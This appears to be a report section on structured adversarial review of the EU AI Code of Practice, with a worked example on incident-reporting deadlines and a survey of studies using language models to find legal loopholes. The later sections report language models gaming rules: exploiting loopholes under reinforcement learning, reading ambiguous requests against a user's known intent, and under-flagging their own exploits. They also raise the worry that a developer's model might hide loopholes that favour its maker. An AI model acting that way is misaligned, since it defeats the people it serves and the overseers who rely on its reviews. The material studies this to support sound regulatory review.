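Chilson looked for flaws in SB 1047 by imagining ambitious and hostile officials, while Microsoft and Hugging Face read drafts of the Code with their own businesses in mind. Each found problems that the others had little reason to look for. A structured review has several readers with different concerns examine the same text. Unlike an open consultation, which takes whatever comments arrive, it has a fixed scope, assigned roles, a common form for findings and a rule for ranking them.

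Nobody appears to have published an adversarial review of the whole Code. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* comes closest, listing strengths and weaknesses and welcoming the requirement for external evaluations "although potential loopholes remain". The evidence on how to run such a review therefore comes from other tasks, such as judging a crisis plan or forecasting the state of a coral reef, and may not fully apply to legal texts.

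### Fix the version and the scope

The coordinator first decides which text the reviewers will read. Reviewers with an outdated draft can spend weeks on problems that no longer exist, such as the staffing targets that Brundage criticised. The Future of Life Institute offers AI-generated translations of the Safety and Security chapter, but the Code is official only in English, so an apparent loophole in the French version may be a translation error.

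The scope must cover everything that affects a measure's meaning. Under Recital 9, signatories interpret the chapter together with the AI Office's guidance, and the glossary gives some ordinary words special meanings. For example, "including" introduces a minimum list, so a company can't treat the items after it as optional. The plan should also name the methods and scenarios that reviewers will use. Prabhakar and colleagues score national policies on a scale where only red-teaming rules this specific reach the top level.

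Reviews of AI systems can start too late or stay too narrow. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did AI red teaming or worked closely with it. Interviewees called red teaming "the last pass" and described tests limited to lists of keywords and hints that they should let the defending "blue team" win. The interviews show how a company can run a review that is unlikely to change anything, but 17 are too few to establish how common these practices are, and more than half of the interviewees had done the work for less than a year.

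Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that AI companies mostly look for flaws in models they have already built and neglect the people and organisations around them. They want red teams to start while a project is still an idea, by asking whether it solves the right problem and what new problems it might create.

Late in the drafting of a code, a reviewer can still get a word changed, but the drafters are unlikely to reopen a structural choice, such as letting each company set its own risk thresholds. Reviewers should therefore start with the first outline and read each new draft. Later rounds take less work because reviewers need to reread only what has changed and whatever refers to it.

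### Write down what each measure is for

Next, the coordinator writes one sentence on the purpose of each measure, using the recitals and the Act, and asks the drafters to confirm it. Without this sentence, reviewers cannot show that a loophole defeats the measure's purpose. It also stops two reviewers from arguing about a measure only because they read it differently.

People can misread even short, careful questions. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), 76 people forecast 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The agencies that collect the data had checked the questions for clarity, but two still proved ambiguous and drew widely scattered answers. Another question asked for the average number of crown-of-thorns starfish surveyors would see in a two-minute tow along one reef. One participant answered 60,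 then corrected it to 0.6 after seeing the group's estimates. The surveyors' figure was 0.14. A measure in the Code is much longer than these questions and leaves more room for such mistakes.

### Choose the reviewers and give them roles

The most eminent experts may not be the best judges. Hemming and colleagues found no useful link between participants' accuracy and their years of experience, academic title or opinion of their own expertise. Participants nominated 85 men and 37 women as experts, but the women who took part judged their own uncertainty better. Participants gave ranges that should have contained the right answer 80% of the time. The typical woman's ranges did so 81% of the time, and the typical man's 61%. The most accurate participants were not among those their peers had recommended.

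This result suggests recruiting reviewers through several routes and setting a modest entry standard, such as being able to explain what a measure requires. It doesn't show that anyone can review a code, because nearly all of these participants knew something about ecology or a related field.

The group can be small. Groups of five to nine did as well on average as all 58 people who finished the experiment pooled. Hemming and colleagues recommend recruiting 10 to 12 people because about a quarter of the participants dropped out. Recruiting two people for each of six roles gives twelve, or about nine if a quarter drop out.

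- The provider's lawyer looks for the cheapest reading that would survive a challenge. Yew and colleagues recall a comparison by the security writer Bruce Schneier, who likened tax lawyers and accountants to "black-hat" hackers searching the tax code for weaknesses.
- The safety engineer asks what the company's staff would stop doing in order to comply.
- The small developer works out whether a team of twenty could do what the measure requires.
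- The enforcer asks what evidence would prove a breach, and also how an official could stretch the wording, as in Chilson's scenarios.
- The competitor looks for ways to use the measure against a rival.
- The malicious user wants to know what the measure would reveal or leave unprotected.

Assigning reviewers different roles helps keep them from all looking for the same kind of failure. A panel of only lawyers, for example, may find many loopholes but few measures that backfire.

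The evidence for devil's advocacy, or assigning someone to disagree, is weaker than its reputation suggests. Majumdar and colleagues recount that Israeli intelligence set up a unit to challenge prevailing assumptions after analysts failed to foresee the attack that began the 1973 Yom Kippur War. The unit's existence does not show that it improved anyone's judgement, and the popular story of a "tenth man" who must disagree whenever nine others agree is partly fiction. An assigned critic may argue without conviction, which is a reason to give each role to someone who has done similar work.

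People who currently do that work know the most but may have an interest in the outcome. A lawyer who advises a signatory, for example, has a reason not to disclose a useful loophole. A former adviser or an academic who studies compliance is a safer choice.

### Have them work alone before they confer

If a review opens with a meeting, the first or most senior person to speak can set its direction, and the others may drop their own ideas. Reviewers should therefore write down their findings before hearing anyone else's. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) cites a meta-analysis which found that people brainstorm fewer unique ideas in groups than individually. The paper's own experiment with 43 students found no significant difference between people who did the exercise alone and people who did part of it together, but a study that small could easily miss one.

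A premortem gives reviewers a specific task for the time they work alone. In the psychologist Gary Klein's version, a leader briefs the team on a plan and announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness. They then take turns reading out one reason until the lists run out. For a code, the leader might announce that every signatory followed the measure for two years and a serious accident happened anyway.

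In *The premortem*, Collins calls the academic literature on the method thin and corrects its best-known number. Klein wrote that imagining an event as having already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. In the 1989 experiment he cited, by Mitchell and colleagues, people produced about 30% more reasons, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were good.

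Collins describes two later experiments that help fill that gap. In 2010 Veinott and colleagues asked 178 university students to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did, or listing only its cons. Listing only the cons is close to what a devil's advocate does, so this is some evidence for preferring the premortem to a devil's advocate. But lower confidence is useful only if it is warranted, which the experiment did not measure.

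Gallop and colleagues tested premortems on a real case in 2016. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams brainstormed and others held a premortem. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which method each team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. Premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both. They were also better at finding the hard-to-predict risks that the people running the original project had missed. This is the best evidence for using premortems to review a code, because the teams were looking for real flaws, though it comes from a single plan.

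Keysor and colleagues tested whether imagining any definite outcome would lower confidence. They gave 53 students a university's plan for responding to a security breach. Some imagined that the plan had failed and others that it had succeeded. Only those who imagined failure ended up less confident than a comparison group given an unrelated task.

People who use premortems report good experiences. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and concluded that they had greatly improved teams' ability to identify risks. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, report that in about two dozen reviews of US military concepts from 2002 to 2007, a premortem always taught the outside red team Miller led something new. These reports come from people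 who had already adopted the method, so they are stronger evidence that it is practical than that it works better than the alternatives.

Miller and Rosenblum also warn that a participant can use a premortem to weaken a plan, or to delay it by trying to remove every risk. A company that opposes a code could do the same in a review. Separating the search for flaws from decisions about them limits the damage, because a reviewer can then list a weak objection but cannot delay the code.

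A premortem can also test the reviewers' own conclusions. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) recommends letting experts reach a decision, then asking them to assume it is wrong and explain why, first individually and then as a group. The coordinator can do this with the measures in which nobody found a flaw, since reviewers tend to focus on clauses that have already drawn complaints.

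### Record every finding in the same form

Reviewers record each finding on a common form that states the clause, how it fails, the harm that follows and a proposed rewording. Drafters could act on a finding that Measure 9.3 lets a signatory miss a deadline "in exceptional circumstances" without specifying who decides what is exceptional, but not on "The incident deadlines are full of holes". The form also makes duplicates easier to spot, and a reviewer who cannot fill in the harm may find that the flaw is only untidy drafting.

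No experiment on such forms is available, but people who study red teaming have often complained about their absence. Ren and colleagues cite Feffer and colleagues, who found that a lack of clear guidelines and reporting standards undermines red teaming. Majumdar and colleagues add that the exercise is only for show unless the organisation tracks, ranks and fixes the issues it finds.

Miller and Rosenblum recommend that premortems inside government be held quietly, as theirs were, in a trusted group and with no written record, because leaks could distort public debate or weaken support for a plan. A public code does need a record, since outsiders have a fair interest in knowing which flaws the drafters heard about. But a list of unrepaired loopholes also shows people how to exploit them. The coordinator can restrict access to the list until the next draft appears, then publish it with the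 drafters' replies.

### Rate severity, likelihood and ease of repair

A review of the whole Code could produce hundreds of findings, more than the drafters will have time for. Reviewers therefore rate how much harm each flaw could do, how likely that harm is, and how easily new wording could remove the flaw. Without ratings, the drafters are likely to deal first with the findings that arrived early or came from someone important.

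The Delphi method, which researchers developed to collect expert forecasts, keeps ratings independent. Experts answer privately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) compares it with the nominal group technique, which is not fully anonymous and is more useful for making decisions about risks. A review can use Delphi to rate flaws and something like the nominal group technique when the drafters meet to decide what to do.

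Hemming and colleagues used a newer version of Delphi called IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Participants first gave the lowest and highest values they considered plausible, a best estimate, and their confidence that the true value lay within the range. They then saw their group's anonymous estimates, discussed them by email for ten days and answered again in private. They did not have to reach a consensus, and the researchers averaged the answers.

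Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate in the second round, 36 became more accurate overall and 8 became less so. The groups improved less, although six of the eight beat three-quarters of the individuals. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without discussion, so some of the gain may come from taking a second look.

Reviewers of a code face a harder problem, because nobody can later measure the severity of a loophole the way surveyors count starfish. Two uses of IDEA are closer to their task. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, a panel collected emerging issues, scored them anonymously, discussed them and scored them again, which is almost exactly what a review would do with its findings. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, groups judged whether published scientific claims would hold up when other researchers repeated the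 work.

Marcoci, Vercammen and colleagues (2022), in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, propose using IDEA to review scientific papers. They note that peer reviewers commonly agree barely more often than chance and overlook errors in method. They acknowledge that this use of IDEA is untested, and warn that scores can look more precise than they are, because two reviewers may mean different things by the same number. A review should therefore define each score in words. For severity, 5 might mean that the flaw could contribute to many deaths, and 1 that it causes a few hours of unnecessary paperwork.

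### What expert ratings can and cannot show

The largest set of ratings that bears directly on the Code comes from *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), a survey conducted before the Code's first draft appeared. The researchers used earlier literature and a trial survey of 15 people at an AI conference to list 27 measures that AI providers could take. They then invited 303 experts to rate how effectively each measure would reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Each expert also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together.

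Seventy-six experts completed the survey. For each risk, the table gives the share who agreed that a measure would be effective and the nearest provision in the final Code. The risks run from least to most agreement.

| Measure in the survey | Experts who agreed | What the final Code contains |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents, including near misses, and sharing security information | 70–91% | Reports of serious incidents, but no general duty to report near misses |
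| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | A full assessment before release, against the company's own criteria |
| Audits by outsiders before release | 62–87% | External evaluation, with exceptions |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% | No retaliation, as one example of a healthy risk culture |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development when a model crosses them | 51–78% | Risk tiers set by each company |

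The experts rated measures that differ from the ones the drafters eventually wrote, so the first column of numbers is not clear support for the Code. Several experts had stressed the value of reporting near misses.

Uuk and colleagues also told participants to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Those assumptions make sense for comparing ideas, but they exclude most of the problems reviewers look for, such as companies using loopholes or regulators stretching a measure's wording. Drafters can use the ratings to choose which kinds of measure to include, but not to judge whether a particular sentence in the code will work.

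The sample also included only about six people from industry (7.9% of respondents, compared with 17.2% of those invited), so the survey may have missed practical difficulties. AI safety specialists made up 38% of respondents. Another 29 people started the long questionnaire but did not finish it. At least 91% of respondents considered every measure technically feasible, so the answers do little to distinguish easy measures from hard ones. Uuk and colleagues caution that respondents who agreed a measure would work did not necessarily want it, since the survey did not fully consider costs.

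Ratings within a review have the same weakness if reviewers score a measure by its title. They should rate the finding recorded on the form, with its clause and scenario in front of them.

### Let the drafters answer

Reviewers sometimes misread the text or do not know what the law allowed the drafters to do. The drafters should therefore reply to each important finding in writing, by accepting it, rejecting it with a reason or passing it to someone who can act on it. For example, an enforcer might object that the two-day reporting deadline applies only to a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, so it may not cover a three-day power cut that engineers then repair. The drafters could answer that the phrase comes from the Act's definition of a serious incident and pass the finding to legislators.

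Drafters also tend to defend their own work, so they should not be able to delete a finding. Marcoci and colleagues suggest that reviewers of scientific papers try to resolve misunderstandings without being forced to agree, and that the editor see any disagreement that remains. For a code, the AI Office could receive the unresolved findings with both sides' reasons.

The exchange works better if reviewers and drafters don't treat it as a contest. Majumdar and colleagues object to red teams that collect "gotcha" findings, and describe red teaming as a joint attempt to learn what could fail under real conditions. They add that an organisation need not address every risk its red team identifies. If drafters can openly decline to act on a finding, they have less reason to dispute that the problem exists.

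### Test the new wording

Fixes can cause new problems, so Majumdar and colleagues recommend that an organisation check for them. For a code, reviewers rerun every recorded scenario on the new text, including those for neighbouring measures. At least some of these reviewers should be new to the review. Hemming and colleagues found that participants held on to their first answers, typically changing only three of 13 best estimates, and a reviewer who proposed a rewording is likely to be even more attached to it.

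In *The “Unintended Consequences” Game*, the economist Martin Shubik (2009) proposed making this kind of testing a permanent part of lawmaking. A small "war gaming group" within the US Department of Justice would test all major new legislation, as armies have tested their plans since the Prussian army began doing so in the early 1800s. Shubik was writing after the 2008 financial crisis, when he expected hasty laws, and he thought lawyers found the loopholes in any new law soon after it passed.

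In the version published by the Levy Economics Institute, the group would design a game around a new law and run it several times with 10 or 20 players. A panel chosen by a body such as the American Bar Association would select the players from lawyers and law students. The person or team that found the most egregious loophole would win about $1 million.

Shubik thought the prize would attract young lawyers and students but few established firms, which could earn tens or hundreds of millions of dollars if the loopholes stayed open. Their absence would limit what the game could find, because they probably know best how clients avoid rules. The incentive would be similar for the Code, because a loophole in the Safety and Security chapter could be worth more than $1 million to a signatory.

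The single prize has other drawbacks. A player who finds a good loophole gains nothing by sharing it before the end, and whoever finds the second-worst loophole gets nothing, even though the drafters need to know about it too. The game also doesn't reward anyone for finding a gap or a counterproductive measure. Smaller payments for each new finding, like those software companies make for reports of security flaws, would avoid most of these problems.

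Shubik and Brewer (1971) argued in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* that free-form games, in which players improvise, are not scientific because nobody can replicate them. They proposed combining them with games that have rigid rules. If one group improvises against the old wording of a measure and another against the new, a better result for the new wording may only mean that the second group was less imaginative. Reviewers can let people improvise to find flaws, but they should record the successful moves and repeat exactly those moves on the new text. AI models may eventually take over some of this repetition.

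### An illustrative review of the incident deadlines

This example uses a real text, Commitment 9 of the Safety and Security chapter, on serious incidents, but the reviewers, scores and new wording are invented. The coordinator uses Recital 10 and the commitment itself to write a statement of purpose: "The AI Office learns of serious harm soon enough to act, and the company keeps the information needed to explain it."

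Measure 9.3 gives a company two days to send an initial report if its model led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, for example to health or property. The company must update the report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The initial deadlines run from when the company becomes "aware of the involvement of their model".

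The provider's lawyer finds a loophole in that starting point. Suppose a security firm emails a company on 1 March with logs suggesting that the company's model wrote the code for a serious cyberattack. The company investigates and confirms the model's role on 12 April. The lawyer argues that the company became aware only then, so the report is due on 17 April. An official could dispute this, because the measure also covers harm that a company reasonably suspects its model caused, and the commitment requires reports "without undue delay". But the measure sets no time limit for investigating a warning.

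The enforcer finds a gap in the list of what a report must contain. The company has to give the start and end dates of the incident, but not the date when it first received a warning or became aware of its model's role. An official who receives the report on 17 April cannot tell from it whether the company is on time or six weeks late.

The malicious user wants to steal the reports and finds a measure that backfires. While an incident is unresolved, the company's updates must add new information as it becomes available, including the inputs that led to the harmful output and any safeguards they got past. The company may redact only what other EU law requires it to redact. Someone who breaks into the systems of the AI Office or a national authority could therefore obtain a working method of attack before the company has blocked it.

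Nine reviewers then rate the findings from 1 to 5. In the first round, five of them give the third finding a severity of only 2. During the discussion, four of the five realize that they had read the rules for the initial report, which does not have to include the inputs, and missed the rules for updates. Those four raise their ratings to 4. The fifth still thinks the authorities will keep the reports safe, and the coordinator records the disagreement. The table gives the median rating after the second round, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

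| Finding | Severity | Likelihood | Ease of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clock starts only when the company accepts that its model was involved | 4 (3–5) | 4 (2–5) | 3 (2–4) |
| The report does not give the date of the first warning | 2 (1–3) | 5 (4–5) | 5 (4–5) |
| Reports on unresolved incidents contain usable attack methods | 4 (2–5) | 2 (1–3) | 3 (2–4) |

The reviewers ask the drafters to answer any finding with a severity of 4 or more first, in order of likelihood, and then to make any repair that takes only a few words. The drafters therefore deal with the clock first, then the attack methods, and add the date while they are changing the clause. Multiplying severity by likelihood, a common way to rank such findings, would give the clock 16, the missing date 10 and the attack methods 8. The missing date would then rank above a leak that could help attackers, because it affects every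 report.

In their reply, the drafters agree that a date is missing. On the reporting clock, they say that a company needs some time to check a warning, or it will report every rumour. On the attack methods, they say that EU law already requires the authorities to keep the reports confidential, and that the AI Office may need the details to warn other companies with the same weakness.

Their first rewording starts the clock when anyone tells the company that its model was involved. In the cyberattack scenario, the report is now due on 6 March. But the competitor points out that a rival could send hundreds of false warnings, each with its own deadline, and the small developer has one person to deal with them all. The AI Office would also receive a flood of useless reports, a danger that one expert raised in the survey by Uuk and colleagues. The second rewording reads:

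> The period for an initial report begins when the Signatory reasonably suspects that its model was involved, and no later than three days after it receives a credible warning. If the Signatory decides that a warning is not credible, it will record the date and its reasons at the time, and show the record to the AI Office on request. The initial report will give the dates of the first credible warning and the first suspicion. Until the Signatory has closed a weakness, it may leave out of its reports any inputs that would let a reader repeat the attack, as long as it tells the AI Office what it left out and lets the Office's staff inspect those inputs.

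When the cyberattack scenario is run again, the report comes by 9 March, 39 days earlier than under the lawyer's reading of the original. The rival's false warnings no longer trigger a deadline, though someone still has to read and log them. A thief who copies the report learns that a weakness exists but not how to use it. The lawyer can still argue about the word "credible", but the company now has to write down its reasons before it knows how the incident will turn out.

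## Using AI models to search rules for loopholes

A panel of nine reviewers might think of a few dozen ways to exploit a measure, while an AI model can propose thousands, so an automated search could supplement human review. Most research so far has used tax law and other rules with measurable outcomes, but the Code has few such rules.

### How an automated search works

In an automated search for loopholes, someone puts the rules in a form that a program can test, and a program or language model proposes conduct. A program, model or person then judges whether the conduct is lawful and whether it defeats the rules' purpose.

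For example, a series of small gains can stretch the Code's "similarly safe" exception. Suppose a programmer writes the exception as a rule that a company may skip external evaluation if its new model scores no more than two points above a model it has already assessed. The program records each model's score and whether outsiders tested it. The company can either release a slightly better model under the exception or pay for an external evaluation. The programmer also writes the exception's purpose as a condition that no model should score more than two points above the last one that outsiders tested.

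The program then tries sequences of actions. Two releases in a row, each two points better than the last, obey the rule but break the condition, so the program reports a loophole. If the programmer rewrites the rule to match the condition, the program finds no such sequence.

That result depends on what the programmer included. A company could still choose an easy benchmark, but the program can find that loophole only if choosing a benchmark is one of its possible actions. The programmer also had to replace the Code's phrase "no material increase" with a number.

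### Translating rules into code

In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) tried this approach on the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that multinational companies used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax. They translated selected corporate and tax provisions from several jurisdictions into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. Their simulated company starts in the United States with a patent. It can set up subsidiaries abroad and license or transfer the patent to them. It earns a fixed revenue in each of four countries.

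The program generated many plans and ranked them by profit after tax. The researchers compared only plans that did the same business in all four countries, so without loopholes the profits should have been nearly equal, but they fell in sharp steps from one group of plans to the next. Plans in the most profitable group used each of two Dutch tax provisions about 2.9 times on average, compared with 0.6 times or fewer in the other groups. A second program looked for what the profitable plans had in common and recovered the core of the scheme, in which an Irish company managed from Bermuda licenses the patent to a Dutch company, which licenses it to the others.

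The researchers knew about the scheme and had encoded the laws it uses, so the experiment shows only that the method can recover a known loophole. Their main obstacle was that even the larger language models they tested were too unreliable at turning legal conditions into code. The researchers left any change in the law to human policymakers, partly because a rule that blocks avoidance may also block honest conduct.

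Their system can hold several interpretations of the same law, each labelled with its legal source, which would suit the Code well. A reviewer could encode three readings of "no material increase" (one point, two points and five points) and run the search on each. The Code needs new wording if a loophole appears under every reading, but guidance from the AI Office may be enough if it appears only under the most lenient one.

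Procedures should be easier to encode than words such as "appropriate". *LegalSim* (2025) simulates lawsuits under machine-readable court rules, with a model as the judge. The litigants played against each other repeatedly and found tactics that were valid at each step but harmful overall, such as running up an opponent's costs and using deadlines to apply pressure. Litigants that learned by trial and error did better than those guided by a language model. The Code's deadlines and reporting steps would suit a similar simulation, which could include a rival that sends false warnings.

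### Searching rules in ordinary language

A language model can also work directly from the text of the rules. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 on real rules with loopholes that institutions later closed by amendment. They removed the amendments and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 systems contained planted loopholes. The last 20 placed the same planted loopholes in invented worlds, such as a magical academy, so that a model could not rely on what it had read about real institutions.

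The researchers gave a language model the rules and a scoring system, and asked it to write plans that would score highly. They did not tell it to look for loopholes. A second model worked out the consequences of each plan, using cause-and-effect rules that the first model could not see, and calculated a score. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule to close it. The first model wrote six plans in each of ten rounds. After each round, the researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes plans like the high-scoring ones more likely.

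They compared this with three ways of producing 60 plans without training the model. The table shows how many of the known loopholes each method found and how many of its plans for the real rules matched an amendment.

| Method | Loopholes found in real rules | Plans matching a real amendment | Loopholes found in invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training after each round | 61.3% | 90.9% | 52.1% |
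| All 60 plans in one batch | 53.8% | 84.3% | 60.6% |
| Combining and altering the best plans | 53.4% | 78.7% | 59.5% |
| Repeated prompting with the new rules added | 42.8% | 79.3% | 50.9% |

Training helped the model find loopholes in the real rules, but a single batch from the untrained model found almost as many as the trained model did, and more in the invented worlds. A reviewer could therefore start with ordinary prompting, which is much cheaper. The results in the invented worlds also suggest that the model was not just remembering old scandals, although planted loopholes may be easier to find.

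The percentages may overstate how useful the plans would be to a drafter. One plan for buying airline tickets matched nine of the ten amendments because it combined many tricks in a single paragraph. It advised travellers not to link a frequent-flyer account to unusual bookings, when the airline could confiscate miles for breaking its terms. That is closer to escaping a penalty than to complying with the rules, so a lawyer would have to separate the loopholes from the evasion.

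In another simulation, based on US rules for generic drugs, the system added rules in roughly the same order as the real reforms. An early one limited a drug company to one 30-month delay of a generic rival, as Congress did in 2003. Later ones resembled bills that Congress has not passed. Such simulations could help drafters anticipate amendments, but all these proposals were public and the model had probably read about them.

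#### Why adding rules may not be enough

Liu and colleagues also extended the search to 100 rounds in five of the real rule systems. For airline tickets, the search found 65 distinct loopholes and added 54 rules. Many of the new rules targeted the wording of a plan rather than how it worked, so the model could reuse the same trick by describing it differently. Raising the penalties in the scoring system as much as twentyfold delayed the first loophole but barely reduced the number found.

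The researchers conclude that loopholes and repairs keep prompting each other, but their results are less bleak than that suggests. By the last round, only 17% of the airline plans obeyed all the accumulated rules, and none did in the other four systems, so the repairs had made compliant exploitation much harder. However, 54 extra rules could also catch harmless conduct. For the Code, it would be better to repair what makes a loophole work and then search again than to ban each example.

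### Drafting as a game

In this cycle, one side looks for exploits and the other looks for repairs. In *Red Teaming the Law*, Yew and Demirchyan describe aligning a regulation's text with its goals as a zero-sum game among several players, where one player's gain is the others' loss. They argue that the ways a regulation leaves open to avoid its rules may shape conduct as much as its requirements do. Yew also worked on the avoision taxonomy for the AI Act.

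In the simplest such game, a drafter chooses the wording of a deadline for incident reports, and a company reads it and decides how to act. The invented numbers below are the company's gains from delaying or weakening its reports, and the drafter loses the same amount.

| When the deadline starts | Company investigates promptly | Company keeps the investigation open | Company reports one incident as several minor ones |
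|---|---|---|---|
| When the company confirms its model's role | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| When the company receives a credible warning | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The drafter should assume that the company will choose the conduct that benefits it most. The drafter could then lose at most 9 under the first wording and at most 4 under the second, so the drafter chooses the second. If nobody had thought of splitting incidents, the drafter would have expected to lose only 2. An automated search helps by finding more kinds of conduct to add as columns in the table.

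Drafting rules is not zero-sum in practice. If the second wording produces hundreds of false alarms, both the company and the AI Office lose, which a zero-sum game cannot represent. It would also treat a harmless saving by the company as a loss to the public. A search built as a zero-sum game can therefore find loopholes but will miss measures that backfire.

### False alarms and missed flaws

A model that proposes thousands of loopholes will be wrong about many of them. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, tested this on 36 US tax-avoidance schemes, mostly from a public list kept by the tax authority, the IRS. They changed one step in each scheme so that it could no longer work, then asked models whether the altered scheme was "viable", meaning that a taxpayer would have a reasonable basis for trying it even if a court might reject it. None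 of the altered schemes was viable, but OpenAI's o3 rated 12 of them as viable, Google's Gemini 2.5 rated 14 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rated 20.

These error rates matter more when real loopholes are rare. Suppose a search of the Code produces 500 candidates, of which 50 are real, and a model screens them as accurately as o3 did. It wrongly passes a third of the 450 false ones, or 150. It also passes about 49 of the real ones, since o3 accepted 35 of the 36 working schemes. Experts then have 199 candidates to check, of which only a quarter are real. At three hours each, that is about 600 hours, or 15 weeks for one lawyer.

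A stricter question would not solve the problem. When the researchers asked o3 whether each of the 36 working schemes was legally "correct" instead of viable, it accepted only 26. A company needs only a defensible reading to exploit the Code, so screening for correct readings would discard some of the loopholes that matter most.

The researchers also asked two older models to invent schemes from the relevant law and a goal. An expert gave full marks to 18 of the 72 results, and one appeared to be entirely new. Models graded these schemes poorly, with a correlation of only 0.30 to 0.48 between their grades and the expert's, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation rose to 0.89 when a model only had to compare a single step with a known answer.

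That difference helps explain why other studies report reliable automated judges. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the judge agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 cases, but it was comparing plans with known amendments. A new loophole has no known amendment to compare it with, so an expert has to decide whether it is real. Liu and colleagues describe their system's output as hypotheses that experts must verify before anyone acts on them.

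AI models also miss flaws. For *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) had lawyers break real legislation with small, plausible changes, such as narrowing a definition so that a safeguard no longer applied. Six models were given both the original and the altered text, and the best found the intended flaw 10% of the time, with a margin of error that included zero. This task was harder than the one Liu and colleagues set, because each puzzle had only one right answer and the models had to trace a definition through the rest of the law. Models reviewing the Code would also have to trace definitions from its glossary through the rest of the text.

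Coordinators could plant flaws to estimate how many flaws their own search misses. Suppose lawyers hide 20 flaws in a copy of the Code, and the search finds five of them along with ten real ones. If real flaws are as hard to find as planted ones, the search has found about a quarter of the real ones too, and about 30 remain. Planting flaws takes work, though. Each puzzle took a lawyer three to ten hours, and each of the 36 tax schemes took at least nine hours to write out and verify.

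These models all date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones are much more capable. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Hacking the Law*, quotes a German project that used language models to find "a substantial number" of vulnerabilities in German law that, as far as its researchers know, nobody had recorded. Schneier thinks such work is still at an early stage. Better models should produce fewer false alarms, but reviewers still need to measure what share of the findings are false alarms on the text they are reviewing.

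Some of this work doesn't need a language model. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools*, compared the text of 1,804 US bills on AI and automated decisions. They found that one model bill shared substantial language with 11 bills besides the one openly based on it. Once an expert has confirmed a loophole, the same kind of comparison could find copies of the clause in other laws.

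### When the purpose is disputed

A judge must know what a rule is for to recognise a loophole in it. In tax law, the researchers could use money as a measure, because a plan that greatly reduces the tax but leaves the business unchanged is suspicious. The Code has no equivalent measure, so a judge could not easily tell whether a company that trains a smaller model is avoiding the systemic-risk threshold or saving money.

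*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) shows that models can misjudge a purpose even when they understand the words. In the first experiment, a model had to keep as many objects as possible but also comply with a user who asked for "some" of them. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave away one object in 318 of 480 trials. When asked separately, it always answered that the user wanted more than one, so it had not simply misunderstood the request.

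A second experiment used rules of the form "A and B or C", whose meaning depends on how the reader groups the terms. The researchers swapped the outcomes in half the cases to see whether a model would change its interpretation to suit its goal. The stronger models sometimes did, in both a card game and a tax problem, but none came close to doing it every time.

The same models correctly identified that an opponent in the card game would want them to score fewer points, but in the tax problem they often answered that the government would prefer the client to pay less tax. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the higher rate as the government's preference only 38% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B only 7%. Some gave the reason that high rates could slow the economy and reduce revenue. That is a real argument in tax policy, but a poor guide to what a particular provision is for. A model judging the Code could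 similarly conclude that regulators would welcome less testing because it speeds up innovation.

In a third experiment, which used 36 short stories, the models were about as likely to exploit a loophole in a boss's request as in a subordinate's. People take such relationships into account, and a company would also take into account how closely the AI Office was watching. The loopholes a model chooses are therefore weak evidence of which ones a company would use.

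Reviewers should give the judge model the one-sentence purpose that the drafters have confirmed for each measure, so that it doesn't have to infer one. Where the purpose is disputed, reviewers can run the judge once with each version. If a plan is a loophole under one version and acceptable under another, people have to decide what the measure is for.

### Who runs the search

Reviewers would most likely use models made by signatories such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A company's model could overlook loopholes that benefit the company, whether by design or as a side effect of training. None of these studies tested for this. The models do have a more general weakness in reviewing their own work. When Liu and colleagues asked their trained model to check its own plans, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative.

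A high score on tests of legal compliance would not prove that a model follows the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that training models to do well on such tests may inadvertently teach them to break the law in ways that are hard to detect. It recommends adding adversarial tests that the benchmarks do not cover.

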